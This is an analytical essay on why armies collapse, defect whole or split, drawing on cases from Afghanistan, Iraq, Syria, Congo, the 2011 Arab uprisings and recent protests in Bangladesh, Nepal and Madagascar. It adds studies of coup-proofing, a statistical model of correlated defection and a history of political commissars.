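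Moscow kept sending fuel, food, weapons and money, worth billions of dollars a year by most estimates. Najibullah used some of this aid to buy the loyalty of militias. His government survived a coup attempt by its own defence minister in 1990 and the loss of the city of Khost in 1991. In September 1991 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop arming their Afghan clients from 1 January 1992. The Soviet Union dissolved before that date.

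The air force soon ran short of fuel, and Najibullah ran short of money for the militias. Early in 1992 he tried to replace a Tajik general in the north with a Pashtun. Officers rebelled in response, and Abdul Rashid Dostum, whose militia had been among the government's most effective troops, joined them. They took Mazar-i-Sharif in March. That month Najibullah announced that he would step down. By the end of April his army had broken up, and many units had joined rebel factions that shared their ethnic group or political ties.

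Soviet aid ended nearly three years after Soviet troops left. The Afghan army survived the troops' departure but dissolved within four months of losing the aid, which is good evidence that it had depended on the aid to survive. The loss of aid doesn't explain the order in which units left, however. The militias that Najibullah had paid to fight for him had the least reason to stay, and their revolt worsened the prospects of everyone else. When he then promised to resign, every officer in the country could see that the government was finished.

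The United States was still funding the Afghan forces in 2021 and had promised to continue, so a shortage of money can't have been the common cause. That year the forces lost help that Afghans couldn't quickly buy or replace. Afghan mechanics could do most of the maintenance on their Soviet-designed helicopters, but the Americans were replacing these with Black Hawks. According to SIGAR, the change delayed self-sufficiency from 2019 for the older helicopters to at least 2030 for the whole air force. "Aid" therefore covers several things that can fail separately, including wages, fuel, repairs and the belief that a powerful ally will intervene.

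### Mosul in June 2014

ISIS fighters entered Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, on 6 June 2014. Most estimates put their number below 2,000. The city had about 25,000 soldiers and police on paper, but local officials and officers later said at most 10,000 were there.

Some of the missing men were "ghost soldiers", who either did not exist or gave their officers part of their wages to be allowed to stay home. In November 2014 Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi announced that investigators had found 50,000 of them in four divisions. Most of these absences must have begun as private bargains between a soldier and an officer, long before ISIS arrived. But the same corrupt system encouraged them in many units, and the payroll hid how many there were, so a general deploying battalions would not have known which were nearly empty.

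Police in the west of the city fought for several days. On the night of 9 June, two of Iraq's most senior generals, Abboud Qanbar and Ali Ghaidan, crossed from the west bank of the Tigris to the east. Lieutenant General Mahdi al-Gharawi, who commanded operations in the province, later said that soldiers saw their convoy and assumed the generals were running away. By his account, units in the east that had hardly fought dissolved during the night. Gharawi had reason to blame others, since the government accused him of dereliction of duty. But if he has the sequence right, the generals' departure affected those units more than the enemy did.

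When a senior commander leaves, one person's failure spreads to others, but it also acts almost like a shared cause because thousands of soldiers react to the same event. They also lose someone who could correct false rumours. Mosul fell to ISIS on 10 June 2014, and Tikrit fell the next day. Iraqi soldiers soon abandoned Kirkuk too, and Kurdish forces took it before ISIS could.

The units that did not collapse had supplies, reinforcements or a cause that the soldiers in Mosul lacked. A garrison that included Iraqi special forces held the oil refinery at Baiji under siege until November, with supplies arriving by helicopter. Samarra and Baghdad also held. On 13 June Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most influential Shia cleric, called for volunteers, and Shia militias reinforced the front. Many of the soldiers who left Mosul were Shia men stationed in a mostly Sunni city, whereas the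 Shia men around Samarra were defending one of their holiest shrines.

### Syria from 27 November to 8 December 2024

The Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and its allies attacked from Idlib, in north-western Syria, on 27 November 2024. They entered Aleppo two days later, took Hama on 5 December and reached Damascus on the 8th. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 attackers faced at least 60,000 government troops.

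Many of those troops were hungry and poor, and their units were short of men. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) describes Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript who earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on extra food. His outpost near Idlib should have had nine soldiers but had three, and his superiors did not trust one of the three with a gun. An Iraqi militia commander knew of a Syrian platoon with eight men instead of thirty. As in Iraq, officers took bribes to let soldiers stay away or sent them home and kept their pay.

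Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah had provided much of the army's command structure and some of its best fighters. Israeli strikes had driven out many Iranian advisers by the spring, and most of Hezbollah's men left in October to fight Israel in Lebanon. Sources told Reuters that the army's central command no longer worked well without them. Russia still bombed the rebels, but there were few effective ground troops to take advantage of the bombing.

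The same army had survived a heavy attack less than five years earlier. In Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, Gregory Waters describes eight days in February and March 2020 when Turkish aircraft and artillery attacked Syrian troops, who had little Russian fire support. More than 400 soldiers died, including everyone in one brigade's command room. Government lines did not collapse, so a temporary loss of Russian fire support was not enough to break the army.

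Waters thinks the officers explain part of the difference. Earlier in the war, Syrian colonels and generals often died at the front. From 2018 the Russians encouraged senior commanders to lead from the rear, and only one of the senior officers reported killed in the first three days of the 2024 offensive was a unit commander. Many captains died, which suggests that smaller units did try to fight. With no senior officer nearby, each company or platoon had to decide for itself whether to stay.

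Those platoons had something like the independence that is supposed to protect a human force, but it did not help them much. Each position in a front line depends on the ones beside it, because a platoon that stays while its neighbours leave soon has the enemy behind it. The line can therefore collapse even if some units decide to fight.

Khouli's own flight shows how hard it is to tell contagion from shared causes. His officer phoned to warn him that a rebel convoy was coming and told him to fight. Instead he put on civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked south. He told Reuters that others threw down their weapons "when they saw one person flee", which is contagion. But he had left because of the convoy and his own misery, and as he walked he saw other groups of soldiers, who had the same enemy, rations and pay, abandoning their posts too.

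Missing and contradictory orders made matters worse. Two Syrian security sources told Reuters that units at Aleppo received no clear plan, and that their commanders told them to work it out for themselves or fall back to Homs. According to New Lines Magazine, more than 6,000 troops at an air base east of Aleppo scattered because their commander was missing and communications had failed. Near Hama, several commanders received orders to withdraw while General Suhail al-Hassan received orders to hold, and government battalions briefly fought each other. New Lines relies heavily on one anonymous senior officer for its account of the high command, but Reuters and Waters also found that the command had stopped working. By the morning of 8 December, when press reports said the army's leaders had told officers that President Bashar al-Assad's rule was over, little of the army remained to be sent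 home.

Al-Hassan's troops fought hard around Qamhana, a town near Hama that had supplied the government with a loyal militia. He was present, he had a clear order, and some of his men were close to their own homes, but the rebels still got through. The government also announced a 50 per cent pay rise. In Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years*, Muhsen AlMustafa, a researcher on the Syrian military, described this as only psychological support for an army that Assad no longer had time to rebuild.

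Researchers disagree about the underlying causes of the Syrian army's collapse. *Anatomy of a Military Fall* (Sayigh, 2024) suggests that the turning point, after which the senior command stopped trying to form new lines and became passive, may have come when the generals sensed that Assad could no longer bring in foreign help. *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime* (Belhadj Klaz, 2024) attributes corruption and desertion to decades of control by competing intelligence services, which weakened the army but also forced its soldiers to fight. Alex Simon, a researcher in Beirut, told The New Arab that misery mattered more than corruption. *The reasons behind the different outcomes of power struggle in Syria* (Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri, 2025) attributes the fall to declining support, even among minorities, the erosion of the army, and a shift in the regional and international balance of power.

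All of these are shared causes, so the dispute matters less for whether forces fail independently than for Syrian history. Sayigh points out that Assad's army recruited heavily among the Alawites, the religious minority to which his family belonged, to secure its loyalty. This also exposed the army to whatever happened to that community. When Alawite families grew poorer and lost faith in Assad, the change affected soldiers in many units at once. Recruiting soldiers who are loyal for the same reasons may therefore make them more likely to desert together.

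### Goma in January 2025

The Congolese army lost Goma, a city on the border with Rwanda, to the M23, a rebel group that had Rwandan support but only a few thousand fighters. DW's *Why DR Congo's army struggles against the smaller M23* (2025) puts the army's strength at about 135,000 in 2022 and reports that military spending more than doubled in 2023.

The UN's *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2025) shows how unevenly the defence failed. In late January, 2,500 Congolese and Burundian troops left the lakeside town of Minova before the enemy arrived. Losing Minova cut the army's supply route across the lake to Goma (International Crisis Group, *Fall of DRC's Goma*), so their departure left the next garrison worse off. At Sake, just west of Goma, most of the army and its allied militias withdrew when Rwandan soldiers approached, while Congolese special forces, UN peacekeepers and southern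 African troops resisted at first.

Rebels and Rwandan troops captured Goma on 27 January after several days of intense fighting, although IPIS's *The new M23 offensive on Goma* (2025) reports pockets of resistance two days later. According to eNCA's *Fire and fury*, the UN peacekeepers stopped fighting once they knew the army was collapsing, and turned to protecting civilians. The army's failure had changed what the peacekeepers thought they could achieve. Bukavu, the next provincial capital, fell on 16 February without major combat.

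The enemy's strength was itself a shared cause of failure, because a strong enough attacker can defeat one unit after another even if all of them fight properly. The UN experts estimated conservatively that 6,000 Rwandan troops were active in the region in January and February, with jamming equipment, armed drones and air defences. Fred Bauma, who heads the Congolese research institute Ebuteli, said in The Star's *Why Congo's vast army is struggling* (2025) that the conflict had two aspects, Rwandan support for the rebels and the Congolese government's own weaknesses.

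There is good evidence of those weaknesses, though some of it comes from interested parties. KT Press' *The Congolese army is the worst possible partner for the U.S* (2026) describes a leaked Congolese report that found a fragile chain of command, poor cohesion and too little rotation of troops. KT Press is Rwandan and plainly hostile, but it was relaying findings that the magazine *Jeune Afrique* had obtained. The North Africa Post's *DRC* reports that soldiers earned about $100 a month and that more than 300 stood trial after the retreat, on charges that included desertion and murder. A larger defence budget may do little if soldiers' wages stay this low. In a 2025 paper on the defeat, the researcher Christoph Vogel observes that private contractors also failed to prevent it.

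The Congolese army was weaker on some fronts than on others. The Institute for the Study of War's *Africa File Special Edition* reports that Congolese forces halted an M23 offensive in Lubero, north of Goma, on 24 December 2024, a month before Goma fell. Ugandan troops later helped keep the rebels from advancing there. Foreign support therefore affected how both sides fared on different fronts. In December 2025 the rebels took another city in South Kivu. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, attributes their advances partly to their cohesion, while militias on the government's side fought among themselves and clashed with the army.

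### Armies that don't collapse

Studies of why armies collapse need to include armies that held together. Finding unpaid soldiers, corrupt officers and lost allies after a collapse doesn't show that they made it inevitable, because armies that survived may have had the same problems. Hechter and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of mutinies by including ships that had not mutinied.

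Suppose forty out of a hundred armies fail to pay their soldiers for several months at some point in a decade. Four of the hundred collapse, and all four are among those that stopped paying. Someone who studies only the collapses will find unpaid wages every time, yet 90 per cent of the armies that stopped paying survived. South Sudan's government, for example, left its soldiers without pay for most of 2024, and its army did not dissolve that year.

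Rebels and foreign armies prefer to attack when their opponents look weak, so shortages often coincide with offensives. The Syrian rebels attacked just after Hezbollah had suffered heavy losses. An army with the same hollow units but no enemy ready to exploit them might have lasted for years, as Syria's had since 2020.

Comparing an army with itself at another time avoids some of these difficulties. Goma had fallen to M23 once before, in November 2012. The Rift Valley Institute's *Insight* describes frightened soldiers wandering the streets before they dispersed. A year later, the Congolese army defeated M23 with help from a new UN combat brigade. Iraq's army, which had fled Mosul in 2014, retook the city in 2017 with American and allied air support. These recoveries strengthen the case that support matters, since both armies still had many of their old problems. But both had also changed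 commanders and reorganised units, so support may not explain all of the improvement.

A better method would start with every army that suffered the same loss. The end of Soviet aid in the early 1990s comes close to providing one, because the cause lay in Moscow and not in any client's own army. Four of the governments that lost it were fighting major insurgencies, and all four had recently lost foreign troops or were about to:

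| Government | Foreign troops who left | What happened to its army |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Cuban, 1989 | Dissolved in May 1991 |
| Afghanistan | Soviet, 1989 | Dissolved in April 1992 |
| Cambodia | Vietnamese, 1989 | Survived |
| Angola | Cuban, 1991 | Survived and won the war in 2002 |

Two collapses in four cases would be a very high rate for armies in general, which supports the idea that losing a patron is dangerous. But four cases are too few to show how dangerous, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the collapse rate runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. The survivors also had advantages that Najibullah lacked. Angola could pay for soldiers and weapons with oil, while Cambodia's government signed a peace agreement in October 1991 that brought in UN peacekeepers and led China to stop arming the Khmer Rouge, the government's most dangerous opponents.

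## When does an army defect as a whole during an uprising, and when does it split?

Officers facing an uprising can fight, flee or surrender, as they could against invaders, but they can also change sides and hope to do well under the next government. Several Arab armies faced this choice within weeks of one another in 2011. Egypt's whole army abandoned the president. Libya's and Yemen's armies split into large blocks, some supporting the ruler and others opposing him. In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers left one by one, while most senior commanders stayed.

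Bou Nassif notes in *Endgames*, a book about how Arab armies responded to the uprisings, that the crowds in all these countries were large, began peacefully and had similar grievances. Differences between the armies are therefore more likely than differences between the protesters to explain how each army responded.

### Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria in 2011

Egyptians began mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak on 25 January 2011. Within three days they had overwhelmed the police, and troops moved into the cities. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people. The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of top officers, met without Mubarak on 10 February and took power when he resigned the next day. A few officers had joined the crowds on their own, but no large unit broke away early and none fought for Mubarak at the end.

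Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, describe Mubarak's removal as a coup. In their account, the generals' loyalty shifted during continual conversations within the council, and they removed him to keep the military's control over the state. The army held together because its leaders agreed among themselves before acting.

In Libya, much of the army around the eastern city of Benghazi joined the revolt or went home within days. The interior minister, Abdul Fatah Younis, changed sides there along with special forces. Units commanded by Muammar Gaddafi's sons fought on until rebels and NATO aircraft defeated them. According to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022), members of Gaddafi's clan dominated the air force and the senior army command, and reportedly stayed loyal partly because they had the most to lose.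 Even so, two air force colonels flew their jets to Malta and said they had refused to bomb protesters.

Yemen's army split later and more cleanly, along unit lines. On 18 March gunmen killed about fifty protesters in the capital, Sanaa. Three days later General Ali Mohsen declared his support for the protests, and his armoured division joined him. The Republican Guard, under the president's son Ahmed, stayed loyal, and the two sides later fought each other. Mohsen came from the same tribe as President Ali Abdullah Saleh, so kinship alone can't explain where the army split.

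Syria's losses were larger, but its soldiers mostly deserted individually. *For Money or Liberty* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015), which draws on interviews with about ninety former members of the Syrian forces, cites an estimate that up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted by July 2014. Desertion and combat deaths cut the active forces from 295,000 to 120,000 in three years, yet the paper reports no mutinies. One man told fifteen fellow soldiers, all Sunni Muslims like him, that he planned to leave, and only one went with him.

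At least seventy high-ranking Syrian officers announced their defection between June 2011 and March 2013. Many held staff jobs in logistics and infrastructure, so their departure did little damage to the fighting units. The army lost a huge number of people but kept its chain of command until the collapse of 2024.

Soldiers can desert one at a time and still be responding to the same cause. Most of the deserters whom Ohl and colleagues interviewed left between late 2011 and early 2013, and nearly all described moral objections to what the army was doing. The repression was a shared cause, but the soldiers lacked a safe way to act on it together. The regime had executed soldiers for shirking orders to suppress demonstrations as early as April 2011, and it paid bounties for information about would-be deserters. Asked about the month when the uprising began, 74 per cent of respondents agreed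 that other members of their unit were close friends, but almost 80 per cent said they had not trusted their immediate superior.

These interviews can't show why other soldiers stayed, because the researchers spoke only to people who had left. The same applies to Albrecht and Koehler (2018), who drew on interviews with deserters in Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon. They found that moral grievances and fear explained desertion better than opportunities such as a nearby safe haven, but many soldiers who never deserted may have felt the same grievances and fear.

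### Generals choose, soldiers follow or slip away

Much of this variation makes sense if we treat an army as several actors rather than one, as Albrecht and Ohl do in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016). Soldiers ordered to suppress an uprising can obey, resist by joining the opponents or staging a coup, or exit by staying in barracks or leaving the country. Their choice depends on their rank.

*Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* (Washington Post, 2016), Albrecht's summary of the research, draws on more than a hundred interviews with soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. Because the outcome of an uprising is very uncertain when it begins, a general will usually prefer the good position he already has to a gamble on a better one. A conscript has little to gain from the regime, and he is the one who has to shoot and may be shot at. But he can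 act on his preferences only if his commander has little power to watch and punish him.

This argument can explain all three patterns. If the top commanders agree to abandon the ruler and their subordinates obey, the whole army defects. If one general defects and has a strong hold over his own men, they leave with him as a block. If the generals stay loyal but lose control of the lower ranks, soldiers leave a few at a time. In Yemen, Mohsen paid his men's salaries directly. He also had reasons to defect, since the president had sidelined him and seemed likely to hand power to Ahmed.

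Mohsen's control of the payroll is good evidence because an observer could have known about it before the split. Bahrain is less helpful. Virtually all of its soldiers obeyed orders to clear the protesters in 2011, and Albrecht attributes this to the ease of monitoring troops in such a small country. But the ruling family and most of the soldiers were Sunni, while most of the demonstrators were Shia. Close supervision and shared sectarian loyalty both predict obedience, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

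Koehler and Albrecht tested the role of rank on a larger scale. They identified 77 uprisings in non-democratic states from 1945 to 2014 that were big enough to threaten the ruler. Each had at least 50,000 participants or 3 per cent of the population, drew on several social groups, and lasted at least a week unless repression or a resignation cut it short. Officers staged coups in 22 of the uprisings. All 22 coups succeeded, and senior officers led 18 of them.

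By contrast, junior officers led 58 per cent of the 475 attempts at coups in general between 1950 and 2018. Attempts by senior officers succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for junior officers. Senior officers know more about the mood across the army, and a crisis gives them a reason to meet constantly without arousing suspicion. These advantages help explain how an army can turn against its ruler almost all at once.

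The success rate is probably perfect partly because generals who doubt that their colleagues will join them may wait, and a plot that nobody attempts doesn't appear in the data. The absence of a coup in the other 55 uprisings is not evidence of loyalty, since the army may have obeyed, stood aside or split.

A united decision by an army's leaders can also hide disagreement in the ranks. Koehler and Albrecht suggest that when an order to shoot threatens to break up the army, its leaders may see removing the ruler as an easy solution. The army then defects as a whole because its generals expect that it would otherwise split. Soldiers who would have refused the order on their own never have to, so outside observers see only the generals' decision.

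Generals who remove a ruler during an uprising don't necessarily share the protesters' aims. Koehler and Albrecht call most such coups conservative, because senior officers remove the ruler to protect a system that benefits them. Serious political instability followed 24 per cent of coups during mass uprisings, compared with 12 per cent of ordinary coups. The sample of coups during uprisings is small, so one or two cases could move the 24 per cent figure by several points.

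### How protection against coups shapes the split

Bou Nassif thinks the generals' preferences need explaining too. Rulers who fear their officers take measures against coups, and these measures persist for decades because they create powerful people who benefit from them. Different measures leave officers with different friends, rivals and prospects when an uprising comes:

| Measure against coups | Effect on officers | Likely behaviour in an uprising |
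|---|---|---|
| Filling the officer corps with the ruler's own group | Officers of every rank in that group fear the ruler's fall | The favoured group stays loyal |
| Enriching the top officers | Generals gain and their juniors do not | The army divides by rank |
| Building up police or guards as a counterweight | Officers resent the rival force together | The army abandons the ruler together |
| Setting officers against one another | Officers distrust their colleagues | Officers struggle to act jointly |

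Egypt fits the third row fairly well. Its army had competed with the security services for decades and had little reason to rescue the police in January 2011. Syria fits the first row. The Doha Institute's *Why Most Syrian Officers Remain Loyal to Assad* counts at least ten coups in Damascus between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad, who took power in the last of them, set up several security agencies that spied on the army and on each other. By 2011, his fellow Alawites made up nearly 80 per cent of the officers in some elite units.

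Albrecht and Ohl emphasize hierarchy and Bou Nassif emphasizes group loyalty, and each may explain part of the Syrian case. Ohl and colleagues argue that sect was not the main cause of desertion, since many Sunnis stayed and those who left seldom did so together. But sect could still explain why so few Alawite officers left, because belonging to a threatened group can keep soldiers from deserting even if belonging to the majority isn't enough to make them desert.

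Anyone using this scheme risks fitting it to the outcome afterwards, because most rulers use several measures at once. Saleh promoted his relatives, enriched his generals and built up his son Ahmed's Republican Guard as a rival to Mohsen's division. Someone who knew only this might have predicted that his kin would stay loyal, that the army would split by rank, or that the neglected army would revolt. The rivalry between Ahmed and Mohsen turned out to matter most, but this was harder to see in February 2011.

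Chin and colleagues focus on how far a dictator personally controls the security forces. They measure this by whether he has created loyal paramilitaries, directs the security apparatus himself, chooses senior officers, purges them, and promotes on the basis of loyalty. They argue that favoured units will shoot because they have few prospects under any other government, while neglected units have less to lose and may make a deal with the opposition. A ruler who favours some units to secure their loyalty may therefore make others resentful.

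### Does coup-proofing make defection more likely?

Several statistical studies have linked defection to the measures rulers take against coups. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) reports that security forces are more likely to defect where the ruler has used a broad set of these measures. Philipp Lutscher found a U-shaped relationship for one of them, counterbalancing, which means building separate forces that can fight one another. Defection was more likely at low and high levels of counterbalancing than at medium ones, where rival forces apparently deterred each other without provoking as much resentment.

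Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argues that these studies overlooked why governments divide their forces. Some want rivals that can stop a coup, while others want specialists, such as an army for foreign wars and lighter units for fighting insurgents. India has many separate forces and little risk of a coup, and had no recorded defections during the campaigns of the 1990s. Specialists may be more loyal because they can cope with an uprising, and soldiers don't like to be on the losing side.

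The study covers 928 campaign-years, meaning years in which a given opposition campaign was active, in 91 countries from 1981 to 2006. Security forces defected in 22 per cent of those with a recorded outcome. To measure how far a country divides its forces among specialists, Dworschak uses this index:

2√j + Σs²

Here j is the number of separate ground forces and s is each force's share of all personnel. A single army scores 3. Five forces, with 70 per cent of personnel in the largest and the rest spread evenly among the other four, score about 5. Unequal forces score higher than equal ones, because a small unit beside a large army is more likely to be a specialist unit than a counterweight to the army.

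In a typical country with very low coup risk, Dworschak's model puts the chance of defection in a given year at 76 per cent for a score of 3 and 14 per cent for a score of 5. The published coefficients also allow us to work out the figures for countries with higher coup risk:

| Coup risk | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 76% | 14% |
| Median | 41% | 16% |
| Very high | 3% | 21% |

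Dividing the security forces is associated with fewer defections in most countries, but with more where coups are a serious danger. Dworschak estimates a 98 per cent probability that the first effect is real and an 83 per cent probability that the second is. The second, less certain effect could reconcile the new results with Dahl's and Lutscher's.

I would not rely on the exact percentages. A 76 per cent chance of defection is more than three times the average in the data, and it applies to a rather extreme combination of coup risk and force structure. The outcome is missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years, although the results hold without estimates for those years. Dworschak also infers specialisation from the forces' sizes and the country's coup risk, without observing what the forces do, so a large police force that the ruler built to frighten the army could look like a specialist.

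Dworschak's list of campaigns may also be skewed. It comes from a dataset in which about two-thirds of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Chin and colleagues use a fuller list that adds many little-known failures, and fewer than half of its 327 nonviolent campaigns succeeded. If researchers mostly remember uprisings in which troops wavered, the average chance of defection will look too high.

Neu (2021) studied civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian rulers from 1950 to 2011 to find out why some armies defect while others seize power. The military was more likely to defect than to attempt a coup where the dictator personally controlled the security services. Favouritism gave officers a motive for a coup, but rival agencies and divisions among the officers made one harder. A coup was more likely where the dictator had come to power with the army's help and then replaced it with a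 civilian party. Neu's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Neu's two main examples are Mali in 1991, where officers overthrew the president, and Benin in 1990, where the military backed a conference that stripped the president of power. Benin fits poorly with the idea that personal control makes an army splinter. President Mathieu Kérékou had appointed loyalists throughout the security forces, yet she describes the military as an institution that supported the conference as a whole.

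Chin and colleagues find that personalised forces are more likely to defect once a major protest is under way, and argue that they are also more likely to repress. Both can be true if some units shoot while others leave. But their theory also implies that people seldom protest against such forces unless they are desperate or suspect that some troops will waver. The uprisings that do occur would then be unusually likely to involve defections, so the finding would overstate how much a dictator's favouritism causes them. The risk of defection may also lead to personalisation, since a ruler who distrusts the army has the most reason to interfere with it.

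Most of these studies can't directly show whether an army defects as a whole. Dworschak's measure, for example, records a defection whether one police unit or an entire army changes sides. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) separated kinds of disloyalty in *Disaggregating Defection*. They found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to bring large-scale shifts in loyalty, in which forces shirked, criticised the regime or withdrew their support. Desertion and side-switching were more common in violent campaigns.

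That fits Egypt, where the army stood aside from a mostly unarmed crowd. It may also help explain Syria, where deserters could go to the rebels, whom the remaining soldiers had reason to fear. But even careful measures depend on accurate histories. Dworschak cites Tunisia's army in 2011 as a prime example of an army siding with protesters, which Wolf's research contradicts.

### Why 100,000 soldiers can behave like ten

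Soldiers in a block that shares a recruiter, a commander and a paymaster tend to have the same grievances and hear the same news. If their commander changes sides, staying loyal may mean fighting the men in the next barracks. Soldiers in another block may have the opposite incentives, so one block may defect while another stays loyal.

Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers in ten blocks of 10,000, and each soldier has a 20 per cent chance of defecting in an uprising. If every soldier decides independently, about 20,000 will defect, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 126 soldiers. The ruler can therefore plan on losing almost exactly a fifth of the army.

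Now suppose everyone in a block does the same thing, and the blocks decide separately. The average number of defectors is still 20,000, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(10 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 12,600, which is a hundred times larger than if each soldier decided separately. The share of the army that defects varies as much as it would in a group of ten people deciding separately.

Real blocks are rarely so solid. For N soldiers in blocks of m, with a correlation of ρ between soldiers in the same block, the equivalent number of independent soldiers is:

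N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 1 within blocks, the 100,000 soldiers are equivalent to ten independent soldiers. With a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to twenty, and with 0.1 to about a hundred. Even a weak correlation within large blocks removes nearly all the statistical protection that a big army seems to offer.

The same example shows what a ruler gains and loses by dividing an army that would otherwise act as one:

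| Soldiers who defect | Each decides alone | Ten separate blocks | One body |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Practically never | 11% | 80% |
| Some, but under half | Practically always | 86% | Never |
| Half or more, but not all | Practically never | 3% | Never |
| All | Practically never | 1 in 10 million | 20% |

An undivided army has a one in five chance of defecting as a whole. If the ruler coup-proofs it by dividing it into ten blocks that defect independently, each with the same one in five chance, the risk of losing the whole army almost disappears, but the chance that at least one block defects rises to 89 per cent. A ruler who needs three loyal blocks to survive would fall only if at least eight defected, which happens about once in 12,800 uprisings.

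Civilians may well prefer an undivided army, because if it defects, nobody is left to fight for the ruler. A divided army is likely to leave armed men on both sides, as happened in Libya and Yemen. Chin and colleagues associate such splits with stalemate and civil war.

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the blocks decide independently. Blocks may follow one another, which would make a general defection much more likely than the table shows. They may also be rivals, so that whatever pleases one alienates another. Suppose the ruler can favour only eight of the ten blocks at a time, and the two neglected ones always defect. If each block is equally likely to be neglected, each still has a 20 per cent chance of defecting, but exactly two defect in every uprising, so the army always splits. The correlation between any two blocks is then −1/9, the lowest average correlation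 that ten blocks can have.

Syria's commanders tried to keep conscripts from forming groups that could defect together. They normally posted soldiers away from their home towns, where friends and family could help them desert. One conscript paid an officer 50,000 Syrian pounds to send him to Hama, because a cousin in the rebel Free Syrian Army had told him that people there could help him. Mixing soldiers makes it harder for a whole garrison to change sides, but it doesn't stop individual soldiers from disliking the war, so individual desertion on a very large scale is roughly what we'd expect.

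### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar

Bangladesh's army defected as a whole in August 2024. Student protests had grown into a movement to remove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces. Reuters reported that the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals on the night of 4 August and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day. Waker announced her resignation and promised an interim government.

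There had been unease in the ranks before this, so the generals may have been trying to prevent a split. The police, by contrast, kept shooting into 5 August, and then many abandoned their stations as crowds attacked them. The case therefore counts as a united refusal if only the army is considered, but as a split between two large institutions if all the security forces are included.

Nepal followed a similar sequence in September 2025, although it was a democracy and its army never openly joined the protesters. At least nineteen people died on 8 September, most of them after police fired on crowds protesting against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned while protesters burned parliament and other government buildings. The army stayed united, took charge of security that night and hosted the talks that made Sushila Karki, a former chief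 justice, interim prime minister. The army's conduct would not count as a defection by Dworschak's definition.

In both countries the police did most of the killing and the army decided how the crisis would end. Dividing the work between them didn't save either government. It may have made it easier for the generals to hold back, since they could regard both the shooting and the police as someone else's responsibility.

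Madagascar's army began to defect as a group. Protests over water and power cuts started in late September 2025, and the UN reported at least 22 deaths in the first days. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, a personnel and logistics corps based in the capital, urged others to refuse orders to shoot and then joined the crowd. The soldiers exchanged fire with gendarmes, and one soldier died. The next day CAPSAT claimed command of all the armed forces and installed a new chief of staff, whom the armed forces minister accepted.

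President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and by 14 October CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina had announced that the military was taking power. No large loyalist force fought on. The army had begun in separate blocks, but within four days it was acting almost as one because the other units followed CAPSAT or declined to resist it. CAPSAT had also mutinied in 2009, when it helped Rajoelina take power. Officers elsewhere in the army had seen that mutiny succeed, which may have made them quicker to assume that CAPSAT would win this time.

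These three governments all fell, so they are a poor guide to how often armies defect. In Iran, security forces killed thousands of people during the protests of January 2026, and no major unit changed sides.

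## Do indoctrination and political officers make enforcers behave alike?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards exist to protect the country's political system as well as its borders, and the state selects and trains them for loyalty to its doctrine. Many other governments have tried to make soldiers reliable in this way. To the extent that they succeed, soldiers with different temperaments and opinions will respond to an order in the same way, which weakens any protection their diversity gives.

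Governments use four main methods, usually in combination:

| Method | Why soldiers act alike | What could undo it in every unit |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting believers | Recruiters admit people with similar convictions | Events discredit the doctrine |
| Changing beliefs | Soldiers all learn the same account of the enemy and the cause | Events discredit the doctrine, or leaders change it |
| Watching conduct | Soldiers expect superiors to find out about disobedience | Informers stop reporting, or communications fail |
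| Punishing deviation | Refusing costs more than obeying | The people who punish flee or change sides |

Soldiers who act alike don't necessarily fail together. If twenty battalions each refuse one order in a thousand, they behave very similarly, but their refusals may still be independent. But indoctrination and political officers each give the battalions something new in common, and losing it could affect them all at once.

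### A second officer in every unit

The Bolsheviks attached political commissars to Red Army units in 1918 because many commanders had served the tsar. A commander's orders also needed the commissar's signature. The Soviet leadership moved towards giving commanders sole authority in the 1920s, brought commissars back in 1937, reduced them to deputies in 1940, restored them after the German invasion in 1941, and reduced them to deputies again in October 1942.

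Soviet political officers taught party doctrine, looked after morale and reported on the officers beside them. Their reports went up through the army's Main Political Administration, which answered to the party's Central Committee, so a commander could not easily block an unfavourable one. Party members in each unit also formed a cell, where they discussed and criticised one another's conduct. According to BMMHS's *The Russian Soldier during the Second World War*, the regime brought combat veterans into the party to strengthen its hold on the army, and commissars shot commanders in numerous cases for supposedly failing in their duty.

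In China's People's Liberation Army, a commander and a political commissar of equal rank share responsibility for each unit at regiment level and above. A party committee makes the important decisions, and the commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. In an emergency, the commander can act first and explain to the committee afterwards. Companies have a political instructor and a party branch, a practice that dates from 1927. Political officers have a large say in promotions and report through political departments to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

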